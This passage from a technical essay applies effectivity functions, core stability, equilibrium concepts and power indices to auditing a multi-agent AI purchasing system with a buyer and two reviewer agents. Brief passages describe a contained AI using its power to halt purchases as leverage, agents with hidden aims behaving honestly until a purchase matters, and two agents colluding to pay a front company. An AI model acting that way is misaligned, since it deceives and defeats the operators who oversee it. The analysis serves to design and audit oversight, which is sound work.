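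These beta powers cannot all be guarantees, because player 1 would then ensure a match while player 2 ensured a difference. Each entry describes what a player could do by moving last, and only one player can move last. A beta list can therefore violate superadditivity, so an auditor should not assume that coalitions can exercise all the listed powers at the same time.

The beta list follows from the alpha list, because coalition C is beta-effective for X exactly when the remaining agents cannot force the result outside X. If they could, C would have no reply to the joint action that forces it. Otherwise, C has a reply to each of their joint actions that puts the result in X. An auditor can therefore search an alpha list for contests in which C cannot force X and the remaining agents cannot force the result outside X, since the side that sees the other's decision before making its own wins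 these contests.

An effectivity function is *maximal* if, whenever a coalition C cannot force X, the remaining agents can force O∖X. Alpha- and beta-effectivity then coincide. If C is beta-effective for X, the others cannot force O∖X, so by maximality C can force X.

Both purchasing rules are maximal. Under Rule 1, where one approval is enough, B can force exactly the sets that contain h, and so can the two reviewers together. Any set that one side cannot force lacks h, so the other side can force its complement. A single reviewer can force only the full set, but the other two agents can force any non-empty set. Under Rule 2, the argument for B and the two reviewers applies to any division of the three agents.

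This explains why the table stayed the same when the reviewers could see the proposal. Observation can extend a coalition's powers at most from its alpha list to its beta list, because the other agents can always act as if they had seen nothing. It also explains why the two rules had the same number of entries. With three agents and three outcomes, there are 8 × 8 = 64 pairs of a coalition and a set of outcomes, including the empty coalition and the empty set. A maximal list contains exactly one of (C, X) and its counterpart (N∖C, O∖X), so it has 32 entries, one for the empty coalition and 31 for the others. Every maximal system of this size has the same total, so we can't use the number of entries to tell which rule is safer.

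Majority voting with an odd number of voters is also maximal, as Pauly shows, because either a coalition or the remaining voters always have the majority. Inspections are often not maximal. Suppose a supplier's agent pads one of two invoices while an inspecting agent picks one to check. This is matching pennies again, with the outcomes "caught" and "missed". If the supplier's agent can read the inspector's choice in a shared log before submitting the invoices, it can force "missed". If the inspector can tell from the submission which invoice is padded, it can force "caught". The auditor therefore has to check the list again whenever someone changes the access rights.

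### Success without a guarantee

Suppose now that the supplier's agent pads one of ten invoices and the inspector has time to check nine. The inspector still cannot force "caught", because the padded invoice may be the one it skips. But if it chooses which invoice to skip at random, it catches the padding nine times in ten, whichever invoice the supplier's agent pads. An inspector that can check only one invoice, also chosen at random, catches the padding one time in ten. The two systems have the same effectivity function, because in each of them neither agent can force an outcome alone and together they can force either one.

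We can repair this by replacing each yes-or-no entry with a number. Let e(C, X) be the highest probability of a result in X that C can guarantee by choosing its joint action at random:

e(C, X) = max over p of min over b of Pr(g(a, b) ∈ X),

where p is a probability distribution over C's joint actions, a is the action drawn from it, and b is any joint action of the others. For the inspector that checks nine invoices, e is 0.9 for "caught". For the supplier it is 0.1 for "missed", since the supplier can pad an invoice at random.

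By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, e(C, X) + e(N∖C, O∖X) = 1 in every system with finitely many actions, provided that each side can coordinate its random choices and keep them secret. C is alpha-effective for X when e(C, X) = 1, and beta-effective when e(C, X) is above 0. A beta-effective coalition has a reply that secures X for each joint action of the others, so a random choice among all its own joint actions has some chance of picking the right reply.

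This *graded effectivity* only partly fixes the problem. The inspector's 0.9 falls to 0 if the supplier can see which invoice it will skip. The definition also counts only what a coalition can guarantee whatever everyone else does, so it can miss a large practical power. Suppose that under Rule 2 each reviewer approves 95% of B's proposals, independently of the other. B then gets a payment to x with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. Yet B's graded effectivity for {x} is 0, because the reviewers could refuse. An auditor can estimate the 90% from past approvals, but the estimate holds only while the reviewers keep behaving the same way. It also relies on information about behaviour, which effectivity functions were supposed to make unnecessary.

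Kroupa and Teheux allow an outcome to satisfy a goal to some degree, and measure the degree that a coalition can guarantee. This would suit a goal such as low spending, but it does not measure how likely a coalition is to succeed.

### Powers over several steps

A system that runs for many rounds has an effectivity function for each step, and a coalition's power at one step may differ greatly from what it can eventually achieve. Pauly distinguishes three longer-term powers. A coalition may be able to keep the process within certain states throughout, to make it end in one of those states, or only to ensure that if it ends, it ends in one of them.

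His example is a political body with six members. Members 2, 3 and 4 form a committee that decides by majority which of two versions of a law to propose. The full body then votes, and member 1, who chairs it, decides ties. If the law fails, the committee makes another proposal, possibly the same one, and this can continue forever. Four coalitions of three members can guarantee the following:

| Coalition | Version 1 eventually passes | Some version eventually passes | No version ever passes |
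|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1, 4 and 5 | no | yes | yes |
| 2, 3 and 4 | no | no | no |
| 4, 5 and 6 | no | no | no |

At the first step, members 1, 2 and 3 have the same power as members 2, 3 and 4, because each group contains a majority of the committee. To find out what a group can achieve eventually, we work backwards from the desired final result, repeatedly adding every state from which the group can force the next state to be one we already have, until there is nothing left to add. For members 1, 2 and 3, we start with "version 1 has passed". We add the full body's vote on version 1, which they can win with the chair's casting vote, and then the committee stage, where two of them can choose version 1. For members 2, 3 and 4, the search stops at once because the other three members can reject any law.

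Members 2, 3 and 4 do have the conditional power. They can propose version 1 every time, so no other version can pass. If another rule prevented an endless stalemate, they could choose the law.

A yes-or-no list also omits power gained through repetition. Suppose B may resubmit a refused proposal, and each submission has an independent 20% chance of approval. B cannot guarantee a payment at any step, but its chance of approval within ten submissions is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

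In *State and Path Coalition Effectivity Models for Logics of Multi-Player Games*, Goranko and Jamroga (2012) show that a description of long-term power whose entries are sets of states needs separate lists for what a coalition can force at the next step, what it can maintain forever, and what it can maintain until something else happens. They illustrate this with a version of matching pennies in which a token moves around a triangle. Each round, player 1 may push it one way and player 2 may push it the other way. If both push or both wait, it stays where it is. Neither player alone can ever guarantee that the token reaches a particular new corner, but either can keep it away from that corner forever, and together they can send it to any corner.

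A single list is enough if its entries are sets of *paths*, which are complete sequences of states. Goranko and Jamroga include only the paths that a joint strategy leaves open, so these are actual powers over whole histories. The list depends on the agents' memory. If the two players remember earlier rounds, they can together produce any sequence of corners. Without memory, they must act the same way whenever the token is at the same corner, so they can produce only sequences that eventually repeat. For example, they cannot leave the token in place for one round and then move it. Memory does not affect the simpler powers of reaching a state or staying within a set of states, but it can matter if an auditor wants to know whether agents could carry out a particular sequence of payments.

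### Actions that nobody can identify

An effectivity function may also include powers that an agent does not know how to use. Suppose a payment goes through only if B enters the correct one of 10,000 codes. Whatever the code is, B has an action that works, so an auditor who knows the code will include the payment among the things B can force. But if B does not know the code, it cannot reliably choose that action.

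Goranko and Jamroga handle such cases by restricting strategies. An agent must do the same thing in all situations it cannot tell apart, and a coalition's plan must succeed in every situation any of its members considers possible. B then lacks the power to force the payment, because no single entry is right for all 10,000 codes. If R1 knows the code but only B can enter it, they lack the power too, unless R1 can pass the code to B. The model therefore has to include sending messages among the agents' actions.

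With this restriction, some of the usual conditions for an implementable list no longer hold. If nobody knows the code, a lucky guess could still produce the payment, but even all the agents together cannot guarantee it. This violates N-maximality, the requirement that all the agents together can force any set of outcomes that the rules alone do not exclude. An auditor should not reject a list of usable powers for failing this requirement.

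The restriction accounts for agents' ignorance about the system but not about each other's plans. Suppose two reviewers can release a file only by choosing the same one of two channels, and they cannot communicate. The plan where both choose channel 1 satisfies the definition, and so does the plan where both choose channel 2. Under the definition, the pair therefore has the power to release the file, although neither reviewer knows which plan the other will follow.

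### Does one list capture everything about rights?

Rights theorists have debated whether an effectivity function contains enough information for their purposes. In *Rights as alternative game forms*, Deb (2004) argues that it can. He considers game forms in which agents move in turn and see all earlier moves, and he distinguishes protocol, autonomy and power as three dimensions of rights. He shows that under a certain condition the effectivity function captures every aspect of the game form relevant to rights. He interprets the condition both as a formulation of individual liberty and as a rejection of consequentialism, the view that only consequences matter.

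The condition is essential, because moving in turn is not enough. Suppose robot a moves first at the warehouse gate and b sees what a has done. The alpha lists for working and broken delegation are still identical, but b's decision can affect the gate only if delegation works. If that decision is relevant to b's rights, Deb's condition must exclude at least one of the two systems. Delegation at the gate is a power to give choices to others. McQuillin and Sugden mention that some theorists supplement the effectivity function with a "waiver function", which Deb proposed in 1994 to describe such powers.

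McQuillin and Sugden raise a different objection, that an effectivity function cannot distinguish an *alienable* right, which its holder can give away, from an *inalienable* one. In their main example, a mine owner may employ a worker, and the worker may attend the owner's church. The worker is either unemployed or employed (U or E) and either attends or does not attend (A or N), which gives four outcomes. Employment needs both parties' consent, and an unemployed worker is free to decide about church. Under one set of rules, the employment contract specifies whether the worker attends, and both parties must sign any later change. Under the other, the worker always decides whether to attend.

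The effectivity function is the same in both cases. The worker alone can force {UN} or {UA} by refusing the job, the owner can force {UN, UA} by not offering it, and together they can force any outcome. The rules differ only in what the worker can do after both have agreed to the job. Neither party can reach that situation alone, so the difference does not affect what either can guarantee at the start.

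Their other examples work the same way. A woman chooses how to invest her inheritance while she is single, and the law may give that choice to her husband once she marries. Someone who trades away a good may or may not keep a veto over its resale. The resale case has a counterpart in a shared AI system, where one agent gives another access to a dataset and the second agent may or may not be able to pass it on.

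McQuillin and Sugden propose recording which coalitions can move the system from each state to each other state. We can then derive a separate effectivity function for every state. A right is inalienable if the corresponding power appears in the effectivity function of every state the system can reach. In the mine example, the worker can force attendance or non-attendance at the start under both sets of rules. Once employed, the worker keeps this power only if the right is inalienable.

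Their argument succeeds against a single list drawn up at the start, but their own solution is to use more effectivity functions. Eight years earlier, Pauly's model had already given every state its own list. Another solution is to treat the whole process as a game form in which each strategy is a complete plan, and to compare actual powers. If the right is alienable, the owner can plan to offer only a contract that requires attendance, which leaves exactly {UN, UA, EA} possible. If it is inalienable, any plan that might lead to EA might also lead to EN, because the worker can take the job and then stop attending. The alpha list doesn't show this difference because it includes {UN, UA, EA} in both cases, as a superset of {UN, UA}, which the owner can force either way. The same reasoning distinguishes the two versions of the inheritance and resale examples.

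The missing information can change the outcome even when the agents' preferences are known. Suppose the worker's ranking, from best to worst, is EN, EA, UN, UA, and the owner's is EA, UA, UN, EN. Both prefer employment with church attendance (EA) to unemployment without it (UN). If the worker can give up the right to decide whether to attend, they can sign a contract that requires attendance and reach EA. If the right is inalienable, the owner expects the worker to stop attending once employed and so offers no job, which results in UN. Given the shared list, EA is the only outcome that no coalition both wants to replace and has the power to replace. A prediction based on that list and these preferences would therefore be EA under both sets of rules, which is wrong when the right is inalienable.

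## What proofs establish when preferences are unknown

The prediction for the mine failed even though the analyst knew both parties' rankings. An auditor of a shared system usually does not even know the agents' rankings. From a correct list of powers, the auditor can still draw conclusions that do not involve preferences, as well as conclusions that hold for every preference profile the agents might have.

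### Who can force a payment and who can prevent it

Suppose vendor x in the purchasing system is a front company, and the auditor wants to know who could bring about a payment to x and who could stop one. The auditor can find both in the list of powers, since a coalition can prevent an outcome if it can force the set of all the others, which is {y, h} here.

| Power over a payment to x | Rule 1 (one approval) | Rule 2 (both approvals) |
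|---|---|---|
| Can force it and can prevent it | B and R1; B and R2; all three | All three |
| Can only prevent it | B; R1 and R2 | Every single agent and every pair |
| Can do neither | R1; R2 | No one |

*Beyond Ability* sorts coalitions in this way and adds a fourth position, being able to force a result but not to prevent it. No coalition is in that position for a payment to x, because every coalition that can force the payment includes B, and B can always prevent it by declining to propose it. Under Rule 1, however, B can force a hold, {h}, but cannot prevent one, because it cannot force {x, y}.

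The paper calls a coalition *fully unable* if it can neither cause a breach nor guarantee that none occurs, and suggests this as a standard for containing an AI system. A contained system that cannot cause a breach but can guarantee that none occurs may use that guarantee as leverage. Rule 2 fails this standard because any one of the three agents can threaten to stop all purchases. But the standard does not suit every role. Under Rule 1, a single reviewer is fully unable, so it cannot stop the payments it is there to check.

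A system is maximal if one side can force a set of outcomes whenever the other side cannot force its complement. In such a system, a coalition is fully unable exactly when the remaining agents can both force and prevent the result. R1's inability under Rule 1 is therefore equivalent to B and R2's joint control. This equivalence fails in matching pennies, which is not maximal, because both players are fully unable.

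The classification also helps when the auditor is unsure which outcomes count as harmful. If a coalition is fully unable with respect to both a narrow set of harmful outcomes and a broader set that contains it, then it is fully unable with respect to every set in between. If it could force an intermediate set, it could force the broader one, and if it could prevent the intermediate set, it could prevent the narrower one. The auditor can therefore check just the narrow and broad sets to cover every definition of harm in between.

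These answers do not show whether a coalition would use its power.

### The core and a cycle of replacements

A coalition C *dominates* an outcome z if it can force some set X that does not contain z, and every member of C strictly prefers every outcome in X to z. The *core* consists of the outcomes that no coalition dominates. An effectivity function is *stable* if its core is non-empty for every preference profile. Mizutani, Lee and Nishino (1994) point out in *On the Equivalency of Balancedness and Stability in Effectivity Function Games* that with m outcomes, n agents and no ties, there are (m!)ⁿ profiles. The purchasing system has 6³ = 216 profiles.

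Rule 1 is not stable. Suppose the agents have these rankings, from best to worst:

- B: x, y, h
- R1: y, h, x
- R2: h, x, y

If the system is about to pay x, the two reviewers both prefer a hold and can force it by refusing. If it is about to hold, B and R1 both prefer paying y and can force that. If it is about to pay y, B and R2 both prefer x and can force that. Each outcome loses to another, so the core is empty. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, with approval rights in place of votes.

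Under Rule 2 the core is never empty. A coalition of one or two agents can force only sets that contain h, so it can dominate a payment only if all its members prefer a hold to that payment. All three agents together can replace an outcome with any other that they all prefer. If there is no payment that all three prefer to a hold, nothing dominates h, so h is in the core. If there are such payments, the one B likes best is in the core. No agent prefers a hold to it, and no outcome is better for all three, because such an outcome would also be a payment they all prefer to a hold, and B would like it better.

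The price is that any one agent can block a payment. Going through the 216 profiles gives the following comparison.

| Core | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only a hold | 98 profiles | 170 profiles |
| One or both payments, but not a hold | 114 profiles | 46 profiles |
| Empty | 4 profiles | 0 profiles |

Rule 2 removes four troublesome profiles, but it also reduces the number of profiles in which a payment is in the core from 114 to 46. These counts are not probabilities, because real agents do not draw their rankings at random.

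### Which lists are stable

An auditor can look for such cycles in the list, without going through the profiles. Holzman (1986), in *On Strong Representations of Games by Social Choice Functions*, proves a general version of the paradox. The agents are divided into groups and the outcomes into the same number of classes, and each group is paired with a class. If the agents outside each group can together force the outcome into that group's class, some profile has an empty core. In that profile, each group ranks its own class last, and the order of the other classes rotates from group to group. Under Rule 1, the agents other than R1 can force x, those other than R2 can force y, and those other than B can force h, so the construction yields the rankings above.

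For voting rules, whether the core can be empty depends on the number of outcomes. Suppose some coalitions are "winning" and can force any outcome, while the rest have no power. Kenjiro Nakamura proved in 1979 that the core is non-empty for every preference profile exactly when there are fewer outcomes than the smallest number of winning coalitions with no member common to all of them. With three voters and majority rule, any two winning pairs share a voter, but the three pairs have no voter in common. The threshold is therefore three, and majority rule guarantees a non-empty core only for choices between two outcomes. In a committee of five that needs four votes, the threshold is five, so the core is always non-empty with up to four outcomes. But the higher quota also lets any two members block a decision.

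If an auditor merges x and y into a single outcome, "pay", Rule 1 also becomes stable, because two outcomes cannot form a cycle. The agents may still disagree about the vendor, but the description no longer shows it. A finding of stability therefore holds only for the outcomes the auditor chose to distinguish.

Moulin and Peleg identified a large class of stable lists in *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory*. In an *additive* effectivity function, each agent has a share of power and each outcome has a share of resistance, and each set of shares adds up to 1. A coalition can force a set of outcomes exactly when its power exceeds the total resistance of the outcomes outside that set. Rule 2 is additive, with power of one third for each agent and resistance of 0.1 for each payment and 0.8 for a hold. One agent can exclude both payments, two agents cannot exclude a hold,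 and three can exclude a hold and either payment.

No such shares fit Rule 1. B and R2 would need more power than the combined resistance of y and h, B and R1 more than that of x and h, and the reviewers (R1 and R2) more than that of x and y. Every agent and every outcome appears twice in these requirements, so adding them up would make 2 greater than 2, which is impossible.

Peleg and Holzman (2017), in *Representations of Political Power Structures by Strategically Stable Game Forms*, describe an elimination procedure that shows why additive lists have a core. In a committee of five choosing among three options, a, b and c, suppose any two members can block an option. Because there are more members than options, at least two members must rank the same option last. The procedure removes that option and sets aside two of the members who rank it last. At least two of the three remaining members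 then agree on which of the two remaining options is worse. The procedure removes that option too, leaving one.

No coalition dominates the survivor. To replace it with something in a set X, a coalition would need two members for every option outside X, including the survivor. The members who removed options in X prefer the survivor to those options, so they will not join. That leaves two members for each removed option outside X, plus the one member the procedure never used, for a total of one fewer than the coalition needs.

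For example, suppose member 1 ranks the options a, b, c; member 2 ranks them a, c, b; members 3 and 4 rank them b, c, a; and member 5 ranks them c, b, a. Members 3, 4 and 5 rank a last. If members 3 and 4 remove a, members 2 and 5 then remove b, and c survives. If members 4 and 5 remove a, members 1 and 3 then remove c, and b survives. The core is {b, c}, which is exactly the set of options that can survive.

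If only the size of a coalition and the number of outcomes matter, an effectivity function is stable exactly when no coalition of s of the n agents can exclude more than ⌈ms/n⌉ − 1 of the m outcomes, where the brackets mean rounding up. Moulin proved this in 1981, and Mizutani and colleagues use it in their own proof. With three voters and three outcomes, any two voters may exclude at most one outcome. Majority rule lets them exclude two, so it is not stable.

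A broader condition applies to lists that treat agents and outcomes unequally. An effectivity function is *convex* if, whenever C can force X and D can force Y, at least one of the following holds:

- C and D together can force X ∩ Y;
- the members common to C and D can force X ∪ Y.

This definition treats the empty coalition as unable to force anything, so for coalitions with no common member, convexity is the same as superadditivity. It adds a requirement only for coalitions that overlap. Under Rule 1, B and R1 can force {x}, and B and R2 can force {y}. These sets have no outcome in common, so convexity would require B, the common member, to be able to force {x, y} alone. B cannot, because both reviewers may refuse, so Rule 1 is not convex.

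Rule 2 is convex. If neither coalition contains all three agents, X and Y both contain h, so their overlap does too, and any non-empty coalition can force any set that contains h. If one coalition contains all three agents, the members common to both are the other coalition, which can already force its own set and therefore the union of X and Y.

Peleg proved that every convex effectivity function is stable, and that every stable one is convex if it is also maximal. Both purchasing rules are maximal, so each is stable exactly when it is convex. A stable effectivity function that is not maximal need not be convex. Mizutani and colleagues cite an example of Peleg's with four agents and four outcomes, a₁ to a₄. Agents 1, 2 and 3 can force {a₁}; agents 1 and 4 can force {a₂, a₃}; agents 2 and 4 can force {a₂, a₄}; and agents 3 and 4 can force {a₃, a₄}. This function is stable but not convex,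 because convexity would require either that agents 1, 2 and 4 can force {a₂} or that agent 4 alone can force {a₂, a₃, a₄}, and neither is true.

Hans Keiding found that acyclicity is necessary and sufficient for stability in general. *Stable Effectivity Functions and Perfect Graphs* (Boros and Gurvich, 1996) still described characterising stable functions as apparently very difficult, and checking a large list can take a lot of computation.

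### Equilibria for every preference profile

The core depends only on the list of powers, but equilibrium concepts concern the actions in a particular game form. A game form with exactly the listed powers is a *representation* of the list. For equilibrium concepts, the question is therefore whether some representation has an equilibrium for every preference profile.

In a *Nash equilibrium*, no agent can get a result it prefers by changing only its own action. Gibbard's paradox, from 1974, shows that rights can rule out such an equilibrium. The two people choosing white or blue shirts each have the right to choose their own colour. The first ranks the results, from best to worst, as "both white", "both blue", "first white and second blue", "first blue and second white". The second likes the two mismatches best, then "both white", then "both blue". If the shirts match, the second person has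 some action that produces a mismatch, which they prefer, because the first cannot force a match. If the shirts differ, the first person can likewise restore a match, which they prefer, because the second cannot force a mismatch. The argument uses only the list of powers, so it applies to every representation of these rights.

The paradox assumes that people do not choose at random. If they can choose at random, every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, as John Nash proved in 1950, but that equilibrium may leave the outcome to chance.

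A list is *Nash consistent* if some representation has a Nash equilibrium for every profile. *Nash Consistent Representation of Constitutions* (Peleg, Peters and Storcken, 2002) shows that these are exactly the lists for which any choice of one set from each agent's beta list has an outcome common to all the chosen sets. An agent's beta list contains the sets that the other agents cannot keep the result out of. The shirt rights fail because the first person's beta list includes the set of two matches and the second person's includes the set of two mismatches, which have no outcome in common. The marriage rules in the story of Angelina pass because "single" belongs to every set on the beta lists, and both purchasing rules pass because h belongs to every such set.

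The guarantee allows B to get its favourite outcome even if both reviewers rank it last. Under Rule 1, every preference profile has an equilibrium in which both reviewers approve everything and B proposes whatever it likes best. Neither reviewer can change the result alone, because the other's approval is enough.

A Nash equilibrium can also be bad for everyone. Under Rule 2, B may propose nothing while both reviewers refuse everything, and no agent can change the outcome alone even if all three want to pay x. A game form is *acceptable* if it has a Nash equilibrium for every profile and no equilibrium outcome is worse for all agents than some other outcome. A list with an acceptable representation must satisfy the condition for Nash consistency, and no two coalitions without a common member can both have the power to exclude the same outcome. If two such coalitions had this power, they could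 both exclude an outcome that every agent ranked first, with all agents indifferent among the rest. No agent could then bring it back alone, so the result would be a Nash equilibrium that is worse for everyone.

Peleg (2002), in *Complete Characterization of Acceptable Game Forms by Effectivity Functions*, proves that these conditions are also sufficient. It follows that an acceptable game form violates *minimal liberalism*, the requirement that at least two agents can each exclude some outcome on their own. If a designer gives two reviewers independent vetoes, then for some preferences the system can get stuck at an equilibrium that every agent likes less than some other outcome. However, Peleg and Holzman report that any Nash-consistent list has a representation that limits this loss. In that representation, for every such equilibrium there is another that is at least as good for every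 agent, and no outcome is better than this second equilibrium for all of them.

A *strong equilibrium* extends Nash equilibrium from single agents to coalitions. No coalition can make all its members better off by changing its joint action while the other agents keep their actions fixed. The result of a strong equilibrium always lies in the core, so no game form with the list for Rule 1 has a strong equilibrium under the cyclic rankings. Moulin and Peleg proved that a list has a representation with a strong equilibrium for every profile exactly when the list is stable and maximal. By Peleg's theorems, a list is stable and maximal exactly when it is convex and maximal.

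The shirt rights show why maximality matters. Their list is convex, so its core is never empty, and for Gibbard's rankings it contains "both white". The first person likes that result best, and the second cannot guarantee anything better by choosing a colour. But whenever both wear white, the second person gains by switching to blue. The core still includes "both white" because it excludes a result only when some group can guarantee something its members prefer, whatever the others do.

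Under strong equilibrium, a coalition can rule out an outcome if all its members would gain by changing plan together, even if they would immediately break that agreement. In a *coalition-proof equilibrium*, a coalition's change of plan counts only if no smaller group within it would then gain by changing plan again. The smaller group's change must pass the same test to count.

Suppose the agents in the purchasing system have the cyclic rankings, Rule 1 applies and everyone acts simultaneously. If B proposes x and both reviewers refuse, the system holds the money. B and R1 would both prefer to pay y, but if R1 approves, B can propose x instead, which B ranks first and R1 ranks last, so an agreement between them to pay y is not self-enforcing. No other coalition can reach a result that all its members prefer to the hold. The hold is therefore coalition-proof, although the core is empty.

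If the reviewers see the proposal before they decide, R1 can plan to approve y and refuse x. B then has no reason to break the deal, so paying y passes the test and the hold no longer does. B and R2 both prefer x to y, but if B proposed x, R2 would do better to refuse it and get a hold. The two versions have the same list of powers, the same preferences and the same empty core, but the coalition-proof result changes from a hold to a payment to y when the reviewers can see the proposal first.

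*Representation of effectivity functions in coalition proof Nash equilibrium* (Keiding and Peleg, 2002) proves that a list has a representation with a coalition-proof equilibrium for every preference profile exactly when it is superadditive and maximal. This condition is weaker than the one for strong equilibrium because the list need not be stable. Keiding and Peleg note that if coalitions can make binding agreements, any improvement available to a coalition can upset a result, so only strong equilibria remain. An auditor applying these theorems therefore needs to know what the agents can commit to, which the list does not show.

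| Some representation has, for every profile | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Shirt rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Nash equilibrium | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nash equilibria, none of them bad for everyone | No | No | No |
| A coalition-proof equilibrium | Yes | Yes | No |
| A strong equilibrium | No | Yes | No |

In all these results the agents know each other's rankings, even if the designer does not. Peleg and Zamir (2013), in *Representation of Constitutions Under Incomplete Information*, drop this assumption. Everyone knows the powers, but preferences are private, and each agent acts on its beliefs about the others. The rules may also decide the outcome partly by lottery. Peleg and Holzman report that any superadditive list that meets the condition on larger sets then has a representation with an equilibrium, so even the shirt rights have one. This setting is the closest to that of agents from different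 organisations sharing a system. However, the theorem guarantees suitable rules only once the agents' possible types, beliefs and payoffs are specified, and an auditor usually lacks this information too.

### What an empty core leaves open

*Complexity of Determining Nonemptiness of the Core* calls a game with an empty core "inherently unstable", because for every outcome, some group of agents has a reason to reject it. Two steps in that inference are doubtful when an auditor applies it to a list of powers.

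Requiring a non-empty core at every profile is a very strong demand. Rule 1 fails it because the core is empty at 4 of the 216 profiles without ties, and those 4 remain the only failures among the 2,197 profiles that exist when ties are allowed. Majority voting by three or more agents over three or more outcomes also fails, except when four agents choose among exactly three outcomes. Yet many committees use majority rule and reach decisions. An auditor who rejected every unstable system would have to reject these committees, and would often end up recommending vetoes, which stop useful payments as well as fraudulent ones.

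An empty core also does not determine what will happen. Korpela, Lombardi and Vartiainen (2020), in *Do coalitions matter in designing institutions?*, call a version of the core myopic because a coalition approves a change whether or not the new outcome will last. In the cycle, R1 joins B to replace a hold with y. B and R2 then replace y with x, which R1 likes less than the original hold. If R1 foresees this, it may leave the hold in place. Korpela and colleagues also consider a stricter core, in which every outcome outside it can be replaced by one inside. This makes a non-empty core more credible as a prediction but does not help when the core is empty.

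Other solution concepts can select outcomes when the core is empty. In the *kingmaker* game, which Peleg and Holzman credit to the economists Leonid Hurwicz and David Schmeidler, agent 1 names agent 2 or agent 3, and the named agent picks the outcome. Coalitions have the same powers in this game as in majority voting by three agents. For a cyclic preference profile, the core is empty, but the game still has a Nash equilibrium in which agents 2 and 3 each pick their favourite and agent 1 names the one whose choice it prefers. *Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities* (2025), which studies how agents divide themselves into groups, gives a case in which the core is empty but a larger solution, the stable set, is not.

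Keiding and Peleg use a stricter form of domination, in which every member of the coalition must prefer every outcome in the set the coalition forces to every outcome outside it. At least one outcome is always undominated in this sense when the list is superadditive and meets the condition on larger sets. These alternatives differ because they make different assumptions about foresight, commitment and the order of moves, and none is the correct prediction for every system.

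It is worse to make the opposite inference, that a system is safe because its core is non-empty. If B alone could force any outcome, the core would always contain B's favourite, and the list would be convex, maximal and stable. Stability means that some outcome is secure against replacement, and that outcome may be the harmful one. A correct list and a known profile support a narrower conclusion, that no strong equilibrium in any game form with that list produces an outcome outside the core. A system may also never produce some outcomes in the core. A review of *Sub-core solutions of the problem of strong implementation* explains that the core gives the largest choice rule that strong equilibrium can implement, and that smaller ones may exist.

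### Restricting the profiles

An auditor can argue that a guarantee need not cover every conceivable ranking. The reviewers disagree about which vendor is better in all four profiles that leave the core empty under Rule 1. If both reviewers compare vendors by price and quality in the same way, the core is never empty, and Rule 1 needs no extra veto. Korpela and colleagues prove their results for any set of admissible preference profiles, so those results still apply when preferences are restricted in this way.

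But this again assumes something about preferences. The evidence for that assumption would probably be the reviewers' instructions or past decisions. An agent with a hidden aim may have the same instructions as an honest one and behave the same way until a purchase matters to it.

It is safer to state the restriction as a condition in the audit's findings. The auditor can report that Rule 1 has a non-empty core as long as the two reviewers agree about the vendors. This is true whatever the agents want, and the operator can then watch for disagreements between the reviewers.

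A restriction that guarantees stability does not rule out collusion, so auditors have to test for collusion directly in experiments. Suppose B and R1 both secretly rank x, the front company, first. Under Rule 1, x is then in the core whatever R2 wants. B and R1 can force the payment, and no coalition that excludes both can prevent it. These preferences create no cycle or instability, so an auditor who checked only for an empty core would find nothing wrong. The danger is visible in the table of who can force a payment to x, which lists B and R1 as a pair.

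## Reducing coalitional power to a number for each agent

An auditor can read the purchasing system's powers from a table because its three agents form only seven coalitions, but twenty agents would form more than a million. The auditor also has to decide which agents to watch most closely and whether a change in the rules has shifted power from one organisation to another. Both tasks are easier with one figure per agent. A *power index* is a formula that computes this figure from the rules.

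### Counting decisive agents

The two best-known indices deal with one yes-or-no result at a time, such as a payment to vendor x. A coalition S is *winning* if it can force {x}, and v(S) is 1 if S is winning and 0 otherwise. An agent i outside S is *decisive* for S if S is not winning but S ∪ {i} is, so that v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = 1.

The Shapley–Shubik index, which dates from 1954, is calculated from every possible order in which the agents can join a coalition one at a time. The agent whose arrival makes the coalition winning is *pivotal* in that order, and an agent's index is the share of orders in which it is pivotal. Rule 1 requires one approval for a payment, and Rule 2 requires both.

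| Order of joining | Pivotal under Rule 1 | Pivotal under Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| B, R1, R2 | R1 | R2 |
| B, R2, R1 | R2 | R1 |
| R1, B, R2 | B | R2 |
| R1, R2, B | B | B |
| R2, B, R1 | B | R1 |
| R2, R1, B | B | B |

Under Rule 1, B is pivotal in four of the six orders and gets 2/3, while each reviewer gets 1/6. Under Rule 2 the last agent to join is always pivotal, so each gets 1/3. With n agents the formula is

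SS(i) = sum over all S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

where the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

The Banzhaf index does not depend on order and is the share of all coalitions of the other agents for which i is decisive. The other two agents form four coalitions, counting the empty one. Under Rule 1, B is decisive for {R1}, {R2} and {R1, R2}, which gives 3/4. R1 is decisive only for {B}, which gives 1/4. Under Rule 2, each agent is decisive only for the other two together, so all three get 1/4.

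The indices therefore differ on whether the stricter rule strengthens the reviewers. A reviewer's Shapley–Shubik index doubles, from 1/6 to 1/3, but its Banzhaf index stays at 1/4. R1's decision matters in one case out of four under each rule. Under Rule 1, that case is when B has proposed x and R2 refuses, and under Rule 2 it is when B has proposed x and R2 approves. The Shapley–Shubik figures always add up to 1, so the reviewers must gain whatever B loses. Dividing the Banzhaf figures by their total also makes the reviewers appear to gain, because the figures become 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 under Rule 1 and 1/3 each under Rule 2.

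Both indices also do not distinguish the power to cause a payment from the power to prevent one, because counting the agents that are decisive for prevention gives the same figures.

An operator cannot always choose the figures first and then find a rule that produces them. Suppose the target is 75% for one agent, 25% for another and nothing for anyone else. *The Inverse Problem for Power Distributions in Committees* (Kurz, 2014) proves that under any voting rule, the normalised Banzhaf figures differ from this target by at least 1/8, summed over all agents. With up to 11 agents, the total error is at least 0.378, and under Rule 1 it is 0.4.

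### Requirements that fix a formula

An *axiom* for a power index is a stated requirement, and a set of axioms can justify a formula if no other formula meets them all. Four axioms determine the Shapley–Shubik index:

- Symmetry: relabelling the agents relabels the figures and changes nothing else.
- Null player: an agent that is never decisive gets 0.
- Efficiency: the figures add up to 1.
- Transfer: when a change in the rules makes more coalitions winning, the change in the figures depends only on which coalitions those are.

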